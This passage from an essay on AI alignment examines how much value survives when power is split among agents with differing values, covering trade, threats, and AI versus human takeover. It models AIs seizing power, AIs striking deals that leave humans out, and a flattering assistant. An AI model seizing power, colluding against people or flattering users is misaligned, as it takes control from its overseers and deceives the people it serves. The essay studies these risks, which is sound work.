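Another response is that real agents never fully maximize their values. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes that perfect maximization requires an impossible amount of computation, so every physical agent only approximates it. Many useful systems could fall far short of it, reliably promoting some result in familiar circumstances without looking for strange new ways to get more of it. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company by unforeseen means, and buyers of AI might have similar preferences.

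Carlsmith points out that we live together without knowing what any of us would do as an all-powerful dictator, and that checks and balances exist partly so that we never have to find out. He regards much of the alignment problem as a problem about the balance of power, since the frightening part is one agent controlling everything. But he doesn't find this very comforting, because advanced AI could upset the balance, including in favor of a person who could then use it to optimize much harder than anyone can now.

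### Dividing the galaxies

When many groups share power, each may still get much of what it values. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of total victory and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. They could agree to remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't need. If each side values this deal at about 60, both do better than by fighting.

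The gain comes from diminishing returns, since each side can satisfy its most important wishes first. The next table covers a harder case, in which each group considers the other's use of resources worthless. It shows the share of the achievable value that a group gets, by its own standards, from a fixed share of 10^22 stars. The logarithmic and bounded functions are the ones used earlier for the wasteful AI.

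| Value grows with | Half of the stars | 1 percent of the stars |
|---|---|---|
| Resources (linear) | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| The square root of resources | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| The logarithm of resources | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Resources, up to a low ceiling | 1 | 1 |
| The square of resources | 0.25 | 0.0001 |

A gamble on total control, with a chance of winning equal to the group's share, is worth 0.50 in the first column and 0.01 in the second, whatever the shape of the value function. With linear values, a deal is worth the same as the gamble, so its only advantage is avoiding the losses from fighting. With concave values, a deal is much better, and even a group with 1 percent of the stars can keep most of what it wants if its curve flattens early enough. The group in the last row has increasing returns and would rather gamble. Tomasik gives the example of someone who thinks a happy brain's value grows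 with the square of its size, though he expects such agents to be rare.

Only one side needs concave values for both to get nearly everything they want. Forethought imagines a world where most people want a common-sense utopia and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could have every other galaxy within reach. The utilitarians would give up only one of about 20 billion galaxies, and the majority would get nearly everything it could want.

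Two linear groups can gain from a deal only if one use of resources serves both. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube can agree on red cubes, as Grace notes, at least until they run short of energy. Hedonists and people who value wisdom might agree to create beings that are both blissful and wise. Suppose each unit of resources spent on such a hybrid achieves a fraction h of the maximum on both views. Splitting the resources evenly gives each group 0.5 of its maximum, so the hybrid is better only if h is above 0.5, and it can at most double what each group gets. If a few uses of matter are far better than all the others, a hybrid is unlikely to score above 0.5 on both views.

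Similar values can leave less room for a deal than different ones. Forethought compares Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but follow different deities, with Claudia, who cares about the environment. Annie and Bob can't create an act of worship that serves both deities, so each probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia than with each other. The classical utilitarians with slightly different ideas of optimal pleasure are in the same position as Annie and Bob. By contrast, in Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015), Victoria cares most about animals, while Paul cares more about poverty. Paul gives up meat, a small sacrifice for him, and in return Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty.

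Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a case in which linear groups can gain far more. A million people each own a galaxy. Each values a galaxy of simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy of some good that everybody wants, such as flourishing civilizations, and nobody values anyone else's simulations. If they all act alone, each gets one galaxy of simulations. If they all create the shared good, each gets a million galaxies of it, which they value a thousand times as much as their one galaxy of simulations.

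Even so, each person gets only a thousandth of what a million galaxies of their own simulations would be worth to them. The deal loses 99.9 percent of the value if the simulations are part of true value, and none of it if they are merely something selfish people want. The deal is also hard to enforce, because each person does best if the others contribute to the shared good and they don't. Forethought thinks a government with the power to tax is the most proven solution.

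Bargaining also makes threats possible. One group might threaten to create something another group hates unless that group hands over resources. Forethought calculates that if groups use 1 percent of all resources to carry out threats, the value of the future falls by only 2 percentage points when harms and goods count equally. If harms count a hundred times as much as goods, the future's total value is negative.

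### Many optimizers, none of them yours

All of these deals assume that someone with power shares your values. Carlsmith doubts that a future shaped by many AIs is much better than one shaped by a single AI if none of them shares your values. It is hard to say why a world divided between staple maximizers and thumbtack maximizers would be much better than a world of paperclips, even if it is less monotonous. Adding more value systems raises the chance that one of them matches yours, but only slightly when very few possible value systems would match. The same problem arises if the AIs' values are complex, because vastly many complex value systems also differ from yours.

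How much it helps to have many optimizers instead of one depends on each optimizer's chance of using resources well and on the shape of value. Suppose that each optimizer independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of using resources well by your standards, and otherwise produces nothing you value. If one optimizer controls everything, the expected value is 0.001 under any shape. If a million optimizers have equal shares, about a thousand of them, with 0.1 percent of all resources, use their shares well. That is worth 0.001 if value is linear, 0.03 under the square root, 0.86 under the logarithm and almost 1 with a low ceiling. Concave value doesn't help if the chance is only one in 10^30, because a million optimizers almost certainly include no good ones, or if the AIs have all learned the same mistake from similar training.

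A commenter on the essay objected that its argument would make ordinary population growth bad for each of us, since every new person is one more agent with different values. Yet few people would prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion. The comparison is fair for the near future, when newcomers produce and trade things. It is weaker for the reachable stars, whose number doesn't grow with the population, and for a world in which people have nothing to offer. Yudkowsky expects AIs to be so much more powerful than humans that they could make deals with one another and leave us out, and a group with no share gets nothing under any of the shapes in the table.

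### Do AIs err as people disagree?

The general argument for fragility applies to human values too. Anyone who expects a nearly right AI to ruin the future, but would trust another person with the same power, needs a reason to think that the AI's errors are larger than human disagreements or of a worse kind. The usual reason is that humans would converge with one another and AIs would not. Forethought doubts this. Humans seem to have too little in common to settle every detail of a narrow target, and if they did converge, the cause might well be the arguments themselves, which would persuade other minds too.

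Grace argues that human values occupy a region rather than a single point, so an AI whose values fall inside that region would be no worse, on average, than rule by a person other than you. The question for alignment is then how close an AI's values must be to human values. But rule by another person may be a low standard. If a typical person's ideal future achieves 10 percent of the possible value by your standards, an AI inside the human range also loses 90 percent. And if the alternative to the AI is a future that many people share, you may be giving up a share that would be worth nearly all of the possible value on a concave view.

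AI errors may also fall outside the human range. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, by Tom Davidson, expects AIs to have better values than people on average, because developers reward them for kindness, while evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty. But Davidson is much less certain about AI values than about human ones, which matters if agents with bad values are more likely to seize power. Suppose that human values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, AI values have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, and only agents below −1 seize power. The humans who seize power average about −1.5, and the AIs about −2.8. Davidson thinks this overstates the danger from AI, because the decision to seize power depends more on respect for rules than on long-term goals. Overall, he leans toward thinking a human takeover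 would be worse, partly because people can be sadistic or vengeful.

The same essay warns that future AIs may learn mostly from automated tasks, which could give them drives that few people would recognize as values, such as an aversion to a clock that shows they are running late. A universe arranged to satisfy that drive would be worth nothing to the utilitarian or the Christian. The flattering assistant is closer to a case of human disagreement, since people also care how pleased others feel, and many would accept some flattery.

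Carlsmith asks whether developers could make an AI's wants easy to satisfy, if that is what makes people safe to live alongside. An AI content with one galaxy could leave all the others to people with linear values, who would lose almost nothing. But this would work only if the AI had no other goal for which it kept wanting more resources. Forethought argues that once people are rich enough to satisfy their ordinary wants, they spend most of any further wealth on whichever goal has the slowest diminishing returns, even if it was a minor one at first. A group that would happily accept one galaxy today might therefore bargain much harder once it had one.
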